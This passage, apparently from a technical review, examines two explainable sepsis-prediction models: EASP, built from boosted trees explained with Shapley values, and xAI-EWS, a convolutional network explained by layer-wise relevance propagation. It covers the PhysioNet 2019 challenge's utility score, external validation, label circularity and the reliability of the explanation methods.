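A developer can limit the problem by removing drugs and test markers from the inputs, which lowers AUROC, or by setting onset at the first sign of suspicion, so that a prediction counts as early only if it comes before the culture. The second method still leaves earlier clues, such as a lactate order, in the record.

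An alarm that follows a doctor's suspicion can still be useful if nobody acts on the suspicion. Futoma and colleagues describe a 37-year-old woman who deteriorated after heart surgery. Their model estimated a high risk of sepsis soon after she entered intensive care, and the estimate rose to near certainty when a high lactate result came back. Staff had ordered that test, so they were presumably worried about her. She got her first antibiotics 17 hours after the model would have raised an alarm, and staff took a blood culture 19 hours after that.

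## Yang et al. 2020: boosted trees explained with Shapley values

In 2019, Meicheng Yang and colleagues at Southeast University in Nanjing entered an international competition to predict sepsis in intensive care. Their model, the Explainable AI Sepsis Predictor (EASP), had the highest score of any entry. Their 2020 paper adds an explanation to each hourly prediction. EASP did well at the two hospital systems that supplied its training data. The organisers also tested each entry on records from a third system, which no team had seen, and there EASP did slightly worse than using no model, by the competition's scoring.

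### The challenge and its data

PhysioNet, an online archive of medical recordings, runs a yearly competition together with the Computing in Cardiology conference. For the 2019 round, as Reyna, Josef and colleagues (2020) explain in *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data*, the organisers collected intensive-care records from three American hospital systems. System A is Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, the hospital behind MIMIC. System B is Emory University Hospital in Atlanta, and the organisers never identified system C. They published 40,336 records from A and B and kept back 24,819 from all three systems for the final test. (The shorter conference paper by Reyna, Josef and colleagues, also titled *Early Prediction of Sepsis from Clinical Data*, puts the hidden set at 22,761.)

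Each record has hourly entries for 40 variables: eight vital signs, 26 laboratory values, and six facts about the patient and the stay, such as age and hours since admission to the unit. The organisers deliberately left gaps and errors in the data. In most records, vital signs have a new value nearly every hour and laboratory tests about once a day.

The label follows Sepsis-3, with onset at suspected infection or at the two-point SOFA rise, whichever comes first. The rise must occur within a 24-hour period, no more than 24 hours before the suspicion or 12 hours after it, and the patient must receive antibiotics for at least 72 consecutive hours. The organisers excluded patients whose onset came in their first four hours in the unit. If the invented patient from the previous section stays on antibiotics, her onset is 14:00 on Wednesday, when the nurse drew the culture. According to PhysioNet's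 *Early Prediction of Sepsis from Clinical Data* (2019), the organisers' page for entrants, the label column changes from 0 to 1 six hours before onset, which for her is 08:00. An onset at 14:00 is stricter than one at the SOFA rise at 23:00, because an early alarm must come before the culture.

The competition drew 853 entries from 104 teams, and the organisers could score a final entry from 88 of those teams. During the competition, teams saw their scores only on hidden patients from A. At the end, the organisers ran each final entry once on the full hidden set. PhysioNet lists Yang's team among those that did not meet all the competition's conditions, so the official first place went to James Morrill's team. Yang's team did win the conference hackathon, which had the same objective.

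### How the utility score works

AUROC does not score early alarms higher than late ones. Reyna and colleagues therefore designed a utility score that adds or subtracts points for every hour of every patient's stay, depending on whether the model raised an alarm in that hour and how far that hour was from sepsis onset.

| Hour | Points for an alarm | Points for no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Septic patient, more than 12 hours before onset | −0.05 | 0 |
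| 9 hours before onset | +0.50 | 0 |
| 6 hours before onset | +1.00 | 0 |
| 3 hours before onset | +0.67 | −0.67 |
| At onset | +0.33 | −1.33 |
| 3 hours after onset | 0 | −2.00 |
| Patient without sepsis, any hour | −0.05 | 0 |

The points change linearly between these times. Hammoud, Ramakrishnan and Henry (2019), the team that came sixth, calculated in *Early Prediction of Sepsis Using Gradient Boosting Decision Trees* that the hour of onset weighs 33.33 times as much as an early hour. This agrees with the penalty of 0.05, because the difference between an alarm and silence at onset is 0.33 + 1.33 = 1.67 points, and 1.67 divided by 0.05 is 33.3.

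The organisers add up the points over all hours and patients and rescale the total:

Utility = (total − total with no alarms) / (best possible total − total with no alarms)

A model scores 1 if it raises an alarm in every hour when an alarm earns points and in no other hour. A model that never raises an alarm scores 0. A negative score means that the model lost more points through false and premature alarms than it gained through useful ones, so a hospital that accepted these point values would do better without it. The score has no lower limit, and one entry scored −2.307 on the patients from C.

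The point values are a judgement, and Reyna and colleagues say that a hospital could choose others. Their values penalise false alarms lightly. For a septic patient with a complete record, a model gains 7.5 points if it raises alarms in all the useful hours and loses 10 if it raises none, a difference of 17.5. That offsets the penalty for 350 hours of false alarms, or about nine full stays of patients without sepsis, whose median stay was 39 hours. So a team that tunes its model for this score will tend to accept many false alarms. But constant alarms for everyone would still score below zero, because patients without sepsis outnumber septic patients by almost 13 to one.

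### The 168 features

Yang and colleagues split the public records at random. They used 34,285 patients to build the model and held back 6,051, of whom 440 had sepsis, for validation. From the hourly grid they computed 168 features:

| Type | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Raw values | 37 | Latest temperature, latest lactate, hours since admission to the unit |
| Measurement frequency and timing | 62 | How often staff measured heart rate, hours between measurements of inspired oxygen |
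| Change over time | 61 | Difference from the last temperature, highest heart rate in the past six hours |
| Points from clinical scores | 8 | Points for creatinine or breathing rate under SOFA, qSOFA or NEWS |

They dropped three of the 40 original variables (direct bilirubin, troponin and fibrinogen) because staff had measured them so rarely.

Yang et al. filled gaps by carrying the last known value forward (forward filling), which hides whether a lactate of 4 is new or nine hours old. The 62 features on frequency and timing restore that information, which is how EASP uses informative missingness. These features can help for a purely medical reason, since an old lactate is weaker evidence of the patient's present state than a new one. They also reveal when staff were worried enough to test often.

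Forward filling leaves a variable empty until it is first measured. XGBoost, the tree method that Yang and colleagues used, accepts empty values and learns during training which branch to send them down. The model can therefore use the fact that a patient has never had a lactate test.

The inputs include no drugs or cultures because the organisers left these out of the data. EASP therefore cannot simply use the first dose of antibiotics as a sign of sepsis, as the network of Futoma and colleagues could have done. However, its inputs do overlap with its label. Four of the eight score features convert blood pressure, creatinine, platelets and bilirubin into points, and the SOFA score, which is part of the label, uses all four.

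Yang and colleagues divided the development patients into five parts and trained five models, each on a different four-fifths, using XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. They chose the settings with a Bayesian optimiser, which uses the results of earlier trials to decide which settings to try next. EASP averages the five models' outputs for each hour and raises an alarm when the average reaches 0.525. The researchers picked this threshold from the range 0.4 to 0.6 because it gave the best utility.

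### Shapley values

Yang and colleagues explain each output with Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 to divide a game's winnings among players who earned them together. Here the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for a given patient at a given hour and its average output.

Suppose a model uses only temperature and lactate. Without either measurement, it predicts the average risk, 5%. For a certain patient, it predicts 9% from temperature alone, 11% from lactate alone, and 21% from both. Together the two measurements add 16 percentage points, and we need to decide how to divide those points between them.

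The answer depends on which measurement comes first. If temperature comes first, it raises the risk from 5% to 9%, and lactate then raises it from 9% to 21%. If lactate comes first, it raises the risk from 5% to 11%, and temperature takes it from 11% to 21%. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

| Order | Temperature adds | Lactate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, then lactate | 4 | 12 |
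| Lactate, then temperature | 10 | 6 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 7 | 9 |

The shares add up to the output (5 + 7 + 9 = 21). Separately, the two measurements would have added only 4 and 6 points. The model adds the other 6 points because the fever and high lactate occur together, and the method splits those points equally between the two measurements.

With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

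φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's expected output when it knows only the features in S. The second bracket is what feature i adds to S. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. In the example, S is either empty or contains the other measurement, and each case has a weight of one half.

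This is the only rule under which the shares add up to the whole, features that always add the same amount get the same share, a feature that never changes the output gets nothing, and the shares for a sum of two models are the sums of the shares for each. The last condition is convenient for EASP because its output is an average of models that are each a sum of trees.

Applying the formula directly is impractical because 168 features form more than 10⁵⁰ sets, so Yang and colleagues used a faster algorithm that exploits the structure of decision trees. Defining v(S) also requires deciding what "not knowing" a feature such as lactate means, because a trained model normally expects all its inputs. Yang and colleagues describe it as the feature being missing. A later section discusses how much such choices affect the accuracy of an explanation, which is a general problem with attributions.

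Yang and colleagues illustrate the result with one hour of a septic patient's stay. Temperature, the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient was breathing, the interval between measurements of that fraction, and lactate all raised the predicted risk. The time between admission to the hospital and admission to intensive care did not look abnormal. They also plot the patient's vital signs and their Shapley values hour by hour, so a reader can see when temperature began to raise the risk. A doctor could check three of the four reasons against the patient, but the interval between measurements reflects how staff kept the record.

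### Results at the hospitals that supplied the training data

On the 6,051 held-out patients, EASP had an AUROC of 0.85 across 233,835 hourly predictions and a utility of 0.430. The evaluation was continuous, without onset matching, which probably inflates the AUROC, as it did for the Charité network in Boston.

EASP raised at least one alarm for 395 of the 440 patients who developed sepsis, a sensitivity of 90% when counted by patient. It also raised one for 2,034 of the 5,611 who did not, a specificity of 64%. Of the 2,429 patients with an alarm, 16% had sepsis, or about five falsely flagged patients for each correctly flagged one. Overall, 7% of patients developed sepsis, so an alarm roughly doubled a patient's chance of having it. The absence of an alarm was more informative, since only 45 of the 3,622 patients without one developed sepsis, or about 1 in 80.

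The sensitivity of 90% also rests on a lenient definition, which counts a septic patient as detected no matter when the alarm came. Yang and colleagues report that about three-quarters of the alarms in correctly flagged patients lost points, which under the scoring rule means they came more than 12 hours before onset. They list these early alarms and the false alarms as a limitation and call for a way to reject false alarms.

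Hammoud and colleagues had the same problem with a different boosted-tree model, and they attribute it to the utility score. At the threshold that gave the best utility, their model flagged 45% of patients without sepsis, and its median first alarm for septic patients came 27 hours before onset. Of 407 septic patients with long enough records, 283 had a higher risk score 15 hours before onset than at onset. They explain that hours near onset count so heavily in the utility score that a model gains by raising its output there even slightly, even if this also raises it in many earlier hours that count for almost nothing. Raising the threshold did not help much, because the early risk scores were as high as the late ones. An alarm 27 hours ahead might still be useful if it identified a patient who needed closer watching, but it's hard to call it a prediction that sepsis is about to begin, and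 nearly half of the patients without sepsis also triggered one.

The timing also shows that EASP's output is not a calibrated probability. If it were, more than half of the hours with an output above 0.525 would fall in the period labeled as septic. Only about a quarter of the alarm hours in correctly flagged patients came within the 12 hours before onset or later, and including alarms in patients without sepsis lowers the share further. A displayed risk of 0.6 therefore does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. The Shapley values have the same problem because they divide up this output.

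EASP's utility was 0.430 on the hidden patients from A and 0.422 on those from B, nearly the same as on the held-back patients, so choosing the threshold for its utility on the public data seems to have done little harm. *Voting of predictive models for clinical outcomes* (Reyna and Clifford, 2020) also lists each entry's score on the public records, which include the patients it was trained on. EASP scored 0.531 on the public patients from A and 0.516 on those from B, about 0.1 higher than on the hidden patients. Some other entries had fitted the public records much more closely. One scored 0.799 on the public patients from A and 0.314 on the hidden ones.

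### The third hospital system

The tests on A and B are internal validation, however well the organisers hid the patients. Only C is an external test. EASP scored −0.048 there, and the leading official entries all fell below zero as well:

| Entry | All hidden patients | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues (EASP, unranked) | 0.364 | 0.430 | 0.422 | −0.048 |
| Morrill's team (1st) | 0.360 | 0.433 | 0.434 | −0.123 |
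| Du's team (2nd) | 0.345 | 0.409 | 0.396 | −0.042 |
| Zabihi's team (3rd) | 0.339 | 0.422 | 0.395 | −0.146 |
| Li's team (4th) | 0.337 | 0.420 | 0.401 | −0.156 |
| Singh's team (5th) | 0.337 | 0.401 | 0.407 | −0.094 |
| Organisers' example model | 0.159 | 0.220 | 0.099 | 0.044 |

Morrill's entry scored slightly higher than EASP on both A and B. EASP ranked higher overall only because it lost fewer points on C, the one new hospital system. The combined score also obscures how poorly the models transferred to C. The scores in the table imply that C accounted for only about 13% of the available points, so a model could lead the competition and still do worse there than one that never raised an alarm.

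The organisers' example, a simple survival regression meant as a template for entrants, did better on C than every leading entry. About a dozen of the 88 entries scored above zero on C, and the best reached 0.193. Most of that dozen did poorly on A and B. The entry that officially came 11th was an exception. It used another form of boosting and scored 0.382 on A, 0.335 on B and 0.048 on C. An entry could therefore do respectably at the training hospitals without falling below zero at the new one, though 0.048 is only a small improvement on having no model.

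The scores may have fallen partly because of the alarm threshold, which affects utility but not AUROC. Reyna and colleagues compared how the entries ranked at each hospital system. Entries with a high AUROC on A also tended to have a high AUROC on C (rank correlation 0.94), but utility on A and utility on C were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). If the models still put patients in a sensible order at C but their outputs ran too high there, a threshold tuned on A and B would produce too many alarms and a negative utility. In that case, a hospital could recover much of the lost utility by resetting the threshold on its own records. But the rank correlation only shows that the better entries stayed better than the others; it doesn't measure how good any of them was. Yang and colleagues give no AUROC for C, so this explanation remains a guess for EASP.

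Reyna and Clifford later reran the submitted code, including that of Yang's team, and combined 70 of the entries into a voting model. For systems A and B, the model raised an alarm when a majority of the entries did. For C, it required alarms from all but one entry, which produces far fewer alarms. They fixed both rules without looking at the utility scores on the hidden patients, and the vote did modestly better than the individual entries on all three systems. The improvement on C under the stricter rule also fits the idea that the entries were raising too many alarms there.

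The gain was modest because the entries made the same mistakes. Their hourly predictions were more alike on C than on A or B, and a vote helps only when its members make different mistakes. The teams worked separately, so this agreement suggests that the mistakes came from what they shared, namely the training data from two hospital systems, the label and the utility score.

Reyna and Clifford also suggest that C may differ so much from A and B that no algorithm trained without C's data could be expected to work there. Reyna and colleagues found that most variables had similar distributions across the three systems, but the relationships between variables could still differ, as could what staff do when a value is abnormal. Such differences would help excuse the teams, but a hospital considering buying such a model would still not know in advance whether it resembles A or C.

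One test in one external hospital system is weak evidence for or against EASP's ability to generalise. A utility of −0.048 is close to zero, and it might have been slightly positive with different penalties. But this is the only result for EASP outside Boston and Atlanta that Yang and colleagues report, and they name generalisation as a weakness. They have published their code, so any hospital with similar records could repeat the test. Other papers, including *Machine Learning Model for Sepsis Prediction in Prolonged and Chronic Critical Illness* (2026), still use the challenge's public records for their own models. Those records all come from hospital systems A and B, so running EASP on them again would not show how it performs at new hospitals.

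### What the feature ranking suggests

To see what EASP relies on overall, Yang and colleagues took the size of each feature's Shapley value, ignoring its sign, and averaged it over all patients. These are the ten features with the highest averages:

| Rank | Feature | Average impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hours since admission to intensive care | 0.272 |
| 2 | Time between hospital and intensive-care admission | 0.222 |
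| 3 | Temperature | 0.218 |
| 4 | Fraction of inspired oxygen | 0.207 |
| 5 | Interval between measurements of inspired oxygen | 0.166 |
| 6 | Lactate | 0.120 |
| 7 | White cell count | 0.109 |
| 8 | Creatinine | 0.105 |
| 9 | Whether the patient is in a medical intensive-care unit | 0.097 |
| 10 | Blood urea nitrogen | 0.082 |

The units are probably log-odds, the usual scale for explanations of XGBoost models. On that scale, an impact of 0.272 multiplies or divides the predicted odds of sepsis by about 1.3, so even the top feature changes the prediction only slightly in a typical hour.

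Doctors would expect several of the entries, such as temperature, lactate, white cell count and two measures of kidney function. The top two, however, describe the patient's path through the hospital. They are not signs of disease and give a doctor nothing to examine or treat.

Hours since admission could be so useful to the model because patients without sepsis tend to leave earlier. In the development set, half of the records without sepsis ended between 25 and 47 hours after admission, while a quarter of the septic records ran past 82 hours. By the fourth day most patients without sepsis have left, so a model can raise its estimate for those who remain without using any of their measurements. Absolute onset matching is meant to remove this shortcut. The shortcut improves predictions in Boston and Atlanta, but it depends on when those hospitals discharge their patients. At a hospital that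 keeps everyone a day longer, it would raise the estimate for people who are only waiting for a bed on a ward.

The time between hospital admission and intensive care admission probably reflects how the patient got there. Among the development patients, the typical septic patient reached intensive care 2.6 hours after entering the hospital, compared with 6.2 hours for the others. Septic patients also had more very long gaps. A quarter of them reached intensive care after more than 64 hours, while the slowest quarter of the others took more than 42 hours. The septic group looks like a mixture of emergencies who went almost straight to intensive care and people who deteriorated after days on a ward. The route such patients take depends on the hospital's beds and admission rules as well as on the illness.

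The oxygen feature, ranked fifth, is the clearest case of informative missingness. Staff set the fraction of inspired oxygen on a ventilator or mask and tend to record it when they check or change the setting, so the interval between records partly reflects how closely they are watching the patient's breathing. In a hospital whose ventilators record their settings automatically, the intervals would be short for everyone on a ventilator, and a short interval would not indicate closer attention. The frequency of heart rate measurements, ranked 11th, raises the same concern.

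Yang and colleagues add up the impacts by type of feature. Raw values account for 54% of the total, change over time for 25%, frequency and timing for 20%, and points from clinical scores for 1%. The 1% for score points is mildly reassuring about circularity, although the trees can learn the same cut-offs from the raw creatinine value, which ranks eighth. The 20% for frequency and timing understates how much EASP relies on the circumstances of care, because hours since admission, time between admissions and type of unit count as raw values. Among the 20 highest-ranked features, these three together with the oxygen interval and the heart-rate frequency make up 37% of the total impact. Adding the oxygen setting, which staff choose, raises the share to 46%.

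EASP has therefore probably learned some of the care routines of two hospital systems along with the signs of disease. Testing on held-out patients from A and B can't reveal this. Reyna and colleagues report that models in the competition did worse on the hidden hospital system, particularly when they had encoded one hospital's habits of data collection. The leading entries don't clearly support this as an explanation for EASP's result on C. Singh's team built its entry around informative missingness, yet its score fell less on C than that of Morrill's team, whose method summarises the shape of each patient's measurements over time. Retraining EASP without the features that describe care and running it on C again would test the explanation directly, but only the organisers can do the run on C, since they hold the records.

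A high Shapley rank does not mean that the model needs the feature. When Yang and colleagues masked the top 20 features, utility on the held-back patients fell only from 0.430 to 0.399. The other 148 features carry much of the same information. For example, if the latest heart rate reading is masked, the six-hour average still carries much of its information. When two features overlap, the trees may split mostly on one of them, leaving the other with a small Shapley value. Training on a slightly different set of patients could reverse their ranks.

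## Lauritsen et al. 2020: a neural network explained by relevance propagation

EASP relies on 168 features that its developers designed by hand, such as the highest heart rate in the past six hours. A neural network can learn such patterns from the hourly measurements, but the fast algorithm that computes Shapley values for trees does not work on networks. Lauritsen, Kristensen and colleagues (2020), a Danish group, used another feature attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a network's output score backward, layer by layer, to the measurements. Their paper, *Explainable artificial intelligence model to predict acute critical illness*, calls the system xAI-EWS, for explainable AI early warning score. At the hospitals that supplied the training data, it ranked patients better than the scores already in use there. Its explanations are easy to read, but they omit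 any evidence against sepsis because of the propagation rule it uses.

### Patients from every ward

xAI-EWS covers hospital inpatients in general, whereas EASP's patients were all in intensive care. The data include every adult resident of four Danish municipalities (Horsens, Hedensted, Skanderborg and Odder) who stayed in hospital between 2012 and 2017. These 66,288 people had 163,050 admissions to four regional hospitals and one university hospital, in departments ranging from emergency medicine to thoracic surgery. Sepsis occurred in 2.44% of the admissions, or about 4,000, and 0.85% ended in death.

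The system predicts sepsis, acute kidney injury and acute lung injury. Lauritsen and colleagues labeled sepsis using Seymour and colleagues' rule. For acute kidney injury (0.75% of admissions), they used a rise in creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood. For acute lung injury (1.68%), they lacked measurements of blood oxygen relative to inhaled oxygen, so they used the first time a patient received noninvasive ventilation or continuous positive airway pressure, two kinds of breathing support. The lung label records a treatment decision, so it would include, for example, a patient who needed breathing support because of heart failure.

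Specialists in emergency medicine chose the 33 input variables, six vital signs and 27 laboratory values. They kept the list short so that doctors and engineers could discuss the explanations, and Lauritsen and colleagues accept that a larger model might have performed better. Like EASP's inputs, the list contains no drugs or cultures, but the network may still use informative missingness in the pattern of laboratory tests. Patients had an average of 39 laboratory measurements per admission, while a day of hourly values for 27 laboratory variables has 648 cells. Even if all 39 measurements fell within one day, 94% of the cells would be empty.

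### The temporal convolutional network

For each prediction, the network receives a grid of 24 hourly rows and 33 columns. If a nurse measured the pulse twice in one hour, the cell holds the average. The network is a temporal convolutional network, the same type that the Charité group used, and it turns the grid into a risk in four steps:

1. A filter, which is a small set of weights, combines four hours of measurements into one number. The network slides the filter along the grid to get one number per hour and replaces negative numbers with zero. It has 64 such filters in each layer. The filters are causal, meaning that the number for 15:00 depends only on data from 15:00 or earlier.
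2. Further layers of filters process these numbers in the same way, six layers in all. Some of the filters are dilated, which means that they skip hours. With a spacing of four, the filter at 15:00 combines the values for 15:00, 11:00, 07:00 and 03:00. Dilation lets a few layers cover a long period, here up to 31 hours, which is more than the whole grid.
3. The network averages each filter's output over the 24 hours, a step called global average pooling, which leaves 64 numbers.
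4. A final layer weights these numbers to produce a score for sepsis and a score for no sepsis, and a softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. If the scores are a and b, the probability of sepsis is eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ), so scores of 1.2 and 0 give 77%.

Lauritsen and colleagues trained a separate model for each illness at each of 0, 3, 6, 12 and 24 hours before onset. This suits a fixed-horizon evaluation, but a hospital would not know which of the five sepsis models to use for a given patient.

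### Accuracy against the older scores

They tested the system by five-fold cross-validation, a form of internal validation. In each of five rounds, they trained on 80% of the data, used 10% to monitor the training, and tested on the remaining 10%, with a different test set each time. All of a patient's data stayed in one of the three parts. The AUROC for sepsis fell from 0.92 at onset to 0.80 a day earlier. In a preprint with the same title, Lauritsen, Kristensen and colleagues (2019) list the result of every round, also for three baselines. These are the averages:

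| Hours before onset | Network | Vital-signs model | SOFA | MEWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 12 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 24 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The network clearly ranks patients better than SOFA and MEWS. Its lead over the vital-signs model is less impressive. That model uses boosted trees and only six vital signs from the latest three hours, yet a day before onset it scored within 0.03 of the network, which had 24 hours of data and 27 laboratory values as well. No baseline gave boosted trees all 33 variables, so the comparison can't show whether the network's advantage comes from its design or from the laboratory values.

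The AUROC at onset is the hardest to interpret because the inputs then extend to the moment when the SOFA score has risen, and they include several of the measurements used to calculate it. Schamoni and colleagues describe this circularity. The AUROC is lower three hours before onset, and some of that difference may reflect the loss of measurements that define the label.

The AUPRC fell much more steeply than the AUROC, from 0.43 (interval 0.36 to 0.51) at onset to 0.08 (0.07 to 0.09) a day earlier. If about 2.44% of the test patients had sepsis, random guessing would give an AUPRC of 0.024, so the network's AUPRC fell from about 18 times that level to about three times. An AUPRC of 0.08 means that, averaged over all levels of sensitivity, roughly 11 of 12 alarms would be false. The 24-hour result may also cover a different group of patients, because someone who becomes septic ten hours after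 admission has no hospital measurements from a day before onset.

For kidney injury, the AUROC fell from 0.88 for predictions made at onset to 0.79 for those made a day earlier. For lung injury, it fell from 0.90 to 0.84, while the AUPRC stayed at 0.23 throughout. Patients who need breathing support may be recognisable a day before, perhaps because many have chronic lung disease, but Lauritsen and colleagues do not examine this.

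### The same cohort with predictions every six hours

A year later, members of the same group questioned this kind of test. Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues (2021), in *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models*, object to its reliance on the onset time and note that the earlier work used random onset matching. To measure how much the timing of predictions matters, they took 19,976 admissions from the same Danish cohort, 6.25% of them with sepsis, and trained five standard algorithms under several set-ups, each with a 12-hour horizon. They did not include a neural network. Three of the set-ups gave these results:

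| When the model makes a prediction | Septic to non-septic samples | Best AUROC | Best AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, 12 hours before onset | 1 to 15 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Every six hours | 1 to 750 | 0.76 | 0.007 |
| Whenever staff recorded an early warning score | 1 to 244 | 0.78 | 0.19 |

The AUPRC of 0.007 is about five times its guessing level, and the AUPRC of 0.47 is about seven times its own, so much of the difference comes from how rare the positive samples are. Their rarity doesn't explain the fall in AUROC, which varied greatly by algorithm. Extra trees, which averages many partly random decision trees, performed best at the fixed time but dropped from 0.91 to 0.57, while XGBoost only dropped from 0.78 to 0.76. So the AUROC of xAI-EWS would probably be lower with regular predictions, but these results are not enough to estimate by how much.

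The model performed surprisingly well when it made predictions only at the times staff recorded an early warning score, with an AUPRC about 47 times the level expected from random guessing. Nearly all vital signs were available at those times, whereas more than a third of the samples in the other two set-ups had no heart rate. Staff also tend to check sicker patients more often, so the timing of the predictions reflects their judgement.

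The group then used Shapley values to see what the models had learned about oxygen saturation. The model trained at the fixed time treated high oxygen saturation as a sign of sepsis, which the group describes as plainly wrong and attributes to a possible bias in the set-up. The models trained under the other set-ups did not. This is the strongest argument for explanations in the group's work, because an explanation exposed a fault in the model with the highest AUROC. Finding the fault required a plot of the whole dataset, and a doctor looking at one patient's alarm could easily have missed it.

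### How relevance passes backward

In a linear model, an input's contribution is its value times its weight. Layer-wise relevance propagation applies this idea to one neuron at a time. It starts with the network's score for sepsis, before the softmax, and calls that number the relevance of the output neuron. Each neuron then divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it. Under the basic rule, neuron j passes neuron i the amount

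Rᵢ←ⱼ = [ aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σ aᵢwᵢⱼ ] × Rⱼ

where aᵢ is the activation (output) of neuron i, wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection, and the sum runs over all neurons that feed j. A neuron adds up everything it receives and passes it on in the same way, until the relevance reaches the 24 × 33 grid. The shares always add up to one, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) calls this property conservation.

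Suppose a neuron has two inputs, with activations of 2 and 1 and weights of 0.5 and −0.4. The products are 1.0 and −0.4, so the neuron's output is 0.6. Suppose its relevance is also 0.6. The basic rule then gives the first input a relevance of 1.0 and the second −0.4, which shows that the first raised the score and the second lowered it.

The basic rule becomes unstable when positive and negative products nearly cancel. If the products were 1.00 and −0.99, their sum would be 0.01, and a relevance of 0.6 would turn into shares of 60 and −59.4. Lauritsen and colleagues use the z-plus rule in the intermediate layers instead, which counts only positive weights:

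Rᵢ←ⱼ = [ aᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ / Σ aᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ ] × Rⱼ

where wᵢⱼ⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. The first input now gets 0.6 and the second gets 0. The evidence against sepsis has disappeared from the display, and the neuron looks the same as one in which nothing opposed the first input.

They prefer this rule because it gives sparser and simpler explanations. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a tutorial by developers of the method, reports that a rule that keeps negative relevance worked well on one image network, but that z-plus was more stable on a deeper one. However, losing negative relevance is a considerable drawback for a doctor. Someone deciding whether to act on a 76% risk would want to know that a normal temperature had lowered the estimate, and the Shapley values in EASP can show this because they have signs.

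Deep Taylor decomposition is the theory behind these rules. It compares a neuron's inputs with a reference point, called a root point, at which the neuron's output is zero. Each input's relevance is its weight times its distance from the root point. Many points give an output of zero, and each choice leads to a different rule. For the example neuron:

| Rule | Root point | Relevance of first input | Relevance of second input |
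|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | (0, 0) | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| z-plus | (0.8, 1) | 0.6 | 0 |
| w-squared | (1.27, 1.59) | 0.37 | 0.23 |

The z-plus rule lowers only the first input until the output reaches zero, so the second input doesn't change and gets no relevance. The w-squared rule uses the nearest point with zero output, where the second input is higher than its actual value, so that input gets positive relevance for not being higher. This can make medical sense. Albumin, a blood protein, tends to fall in serious illness, so if a high value lowers the score, a low value should get some of the relevance for an alarm.

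Lauritsen and colleagues use the w-squared rule for the last step, from the first layer of filters to the measurements, because measurements can be negative after scaling. But the rule has an odd property. It divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to the squared weights:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = [ wᵢⱼ² / Σ wᵢⱼ² ] × Rⱼ

This formula does not use the patient's measurements, so a given neuron in the first layer splits its relevance between pulse and albumin in the same proportion for every patient. Empty cells also receive a share. The explanations still differ between patients because different neurons are active, but they follow the individual measurements less closely than a doctor would probably assume.

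### The displays for doctors

The explanation of a single alarm is a chart of the preceding 24 hours, with one row for each of the ten most relevant variables. Each measurement is a dot whose size shows its relevance and whose colour shows whether the value was low (blue), typical (purple) or high (red) compared with the whole dataset. In the published example, the patient's predicted sepsis risk is 76.2%, and the top three rows show fast breathing, a fast pulse and low albumin.

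Breathing and pulse did not rise towards the end of that patient's chart, but their dots grew. Lauritsen and colleagues infer that the network gives more weight to recent values. The network's design doesn't favour them. Because the filters are causal and the network averages over all 24 hours, a measurement from the last hour can affect only one of the 24 averaged numbers, while an early one can affect many. If the growing dots are accurate, the network learned this emphasis from the data.

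It is harder to judge whether low albumin is a sensible reason, because the article's summary table lists identical albumin values for septic and other patients, with a median of 37. That may be a misprint, since the table also lists what look like blood pH values under lactate.

The population display shows the ten variables with the highest average relevance for each illness, again with a coloured dot for every measurement. For kidney injury, high creatinine and a low estimated filtration rate stand out. Lauritsen and colleagues defined kidney injury by a rise in creatinine, and laboratories usually calculate the filtration rate from creatinine. The pattern they present as an example of what the model has learned therefore largely reflects how they defined the label. Hagmann and colleagues' network similarly relied on bilirubin to predict the liver score.

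The averages include only patients who had the illness, so they can show what drives correct alarms but not false ones, which are far more numerous a day before onset.

### Whether relevance depends on the whole network

Critics of the z-plus rule have a more basic objection, which is that its explanations may hardly depend on how the network makes its decision. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, trace the problem to repeated averaging. Under z-plus, every neuron passes on positive shares that add up to one. Suppose neuron A passes 70% of its relevance to one neuron below and 30% to another, neuron B passes 40% and 60%, and every layer repeats this pattern. The table shows how the relevance ends up if it all starts in A or all in B:

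| Layers passed | All relevance starts in A | All relevance starts in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% / 30% | 40% / 60% |
| 2 | 61% / 39% | 52% / 48% |
| 3 | 58% / 42% | 56% / 44% |
| 6 | 57% / 43% | 57% / 43% |

After six layers, the starting point no longer affects the result. In a real network, the starting point is the output being explained, so the explanations for two opposite answers can be nearly identical. The basic rule avoids this problem because it allows negative shares.

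Sixt and colleagues tested the prediction on three image networks. When they replaced the later layers' weights with random numbers, which ruins a network's decisions, the z-plus explanations barely changed. They also fed random relevance values into the last layer of a network with only six layers. The results at the first layer were virtually identical whatever the starting values, with a median cosine similarity above 0.999999 (1 means the same direction).

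xAI-EWS has six layers of filters and a final weighting layer, and it uses z-plus in all the intermediate ones, so the problem could well affect it. Nobody has published the test on this network, though it would be simple to run: randomise the last layers and see whether the dots change. If they did not, the display would show which measurements activate the early filters, and the large dots for breathing and pulse would reveal little about why the risk was 76% and not 20%. Sixt and colleagues concede that such explanations may be good enough when simple local features are what matters. A fast pulse might be a case of this, since it points towards sepsis almost regardless of what the later layers do with it.

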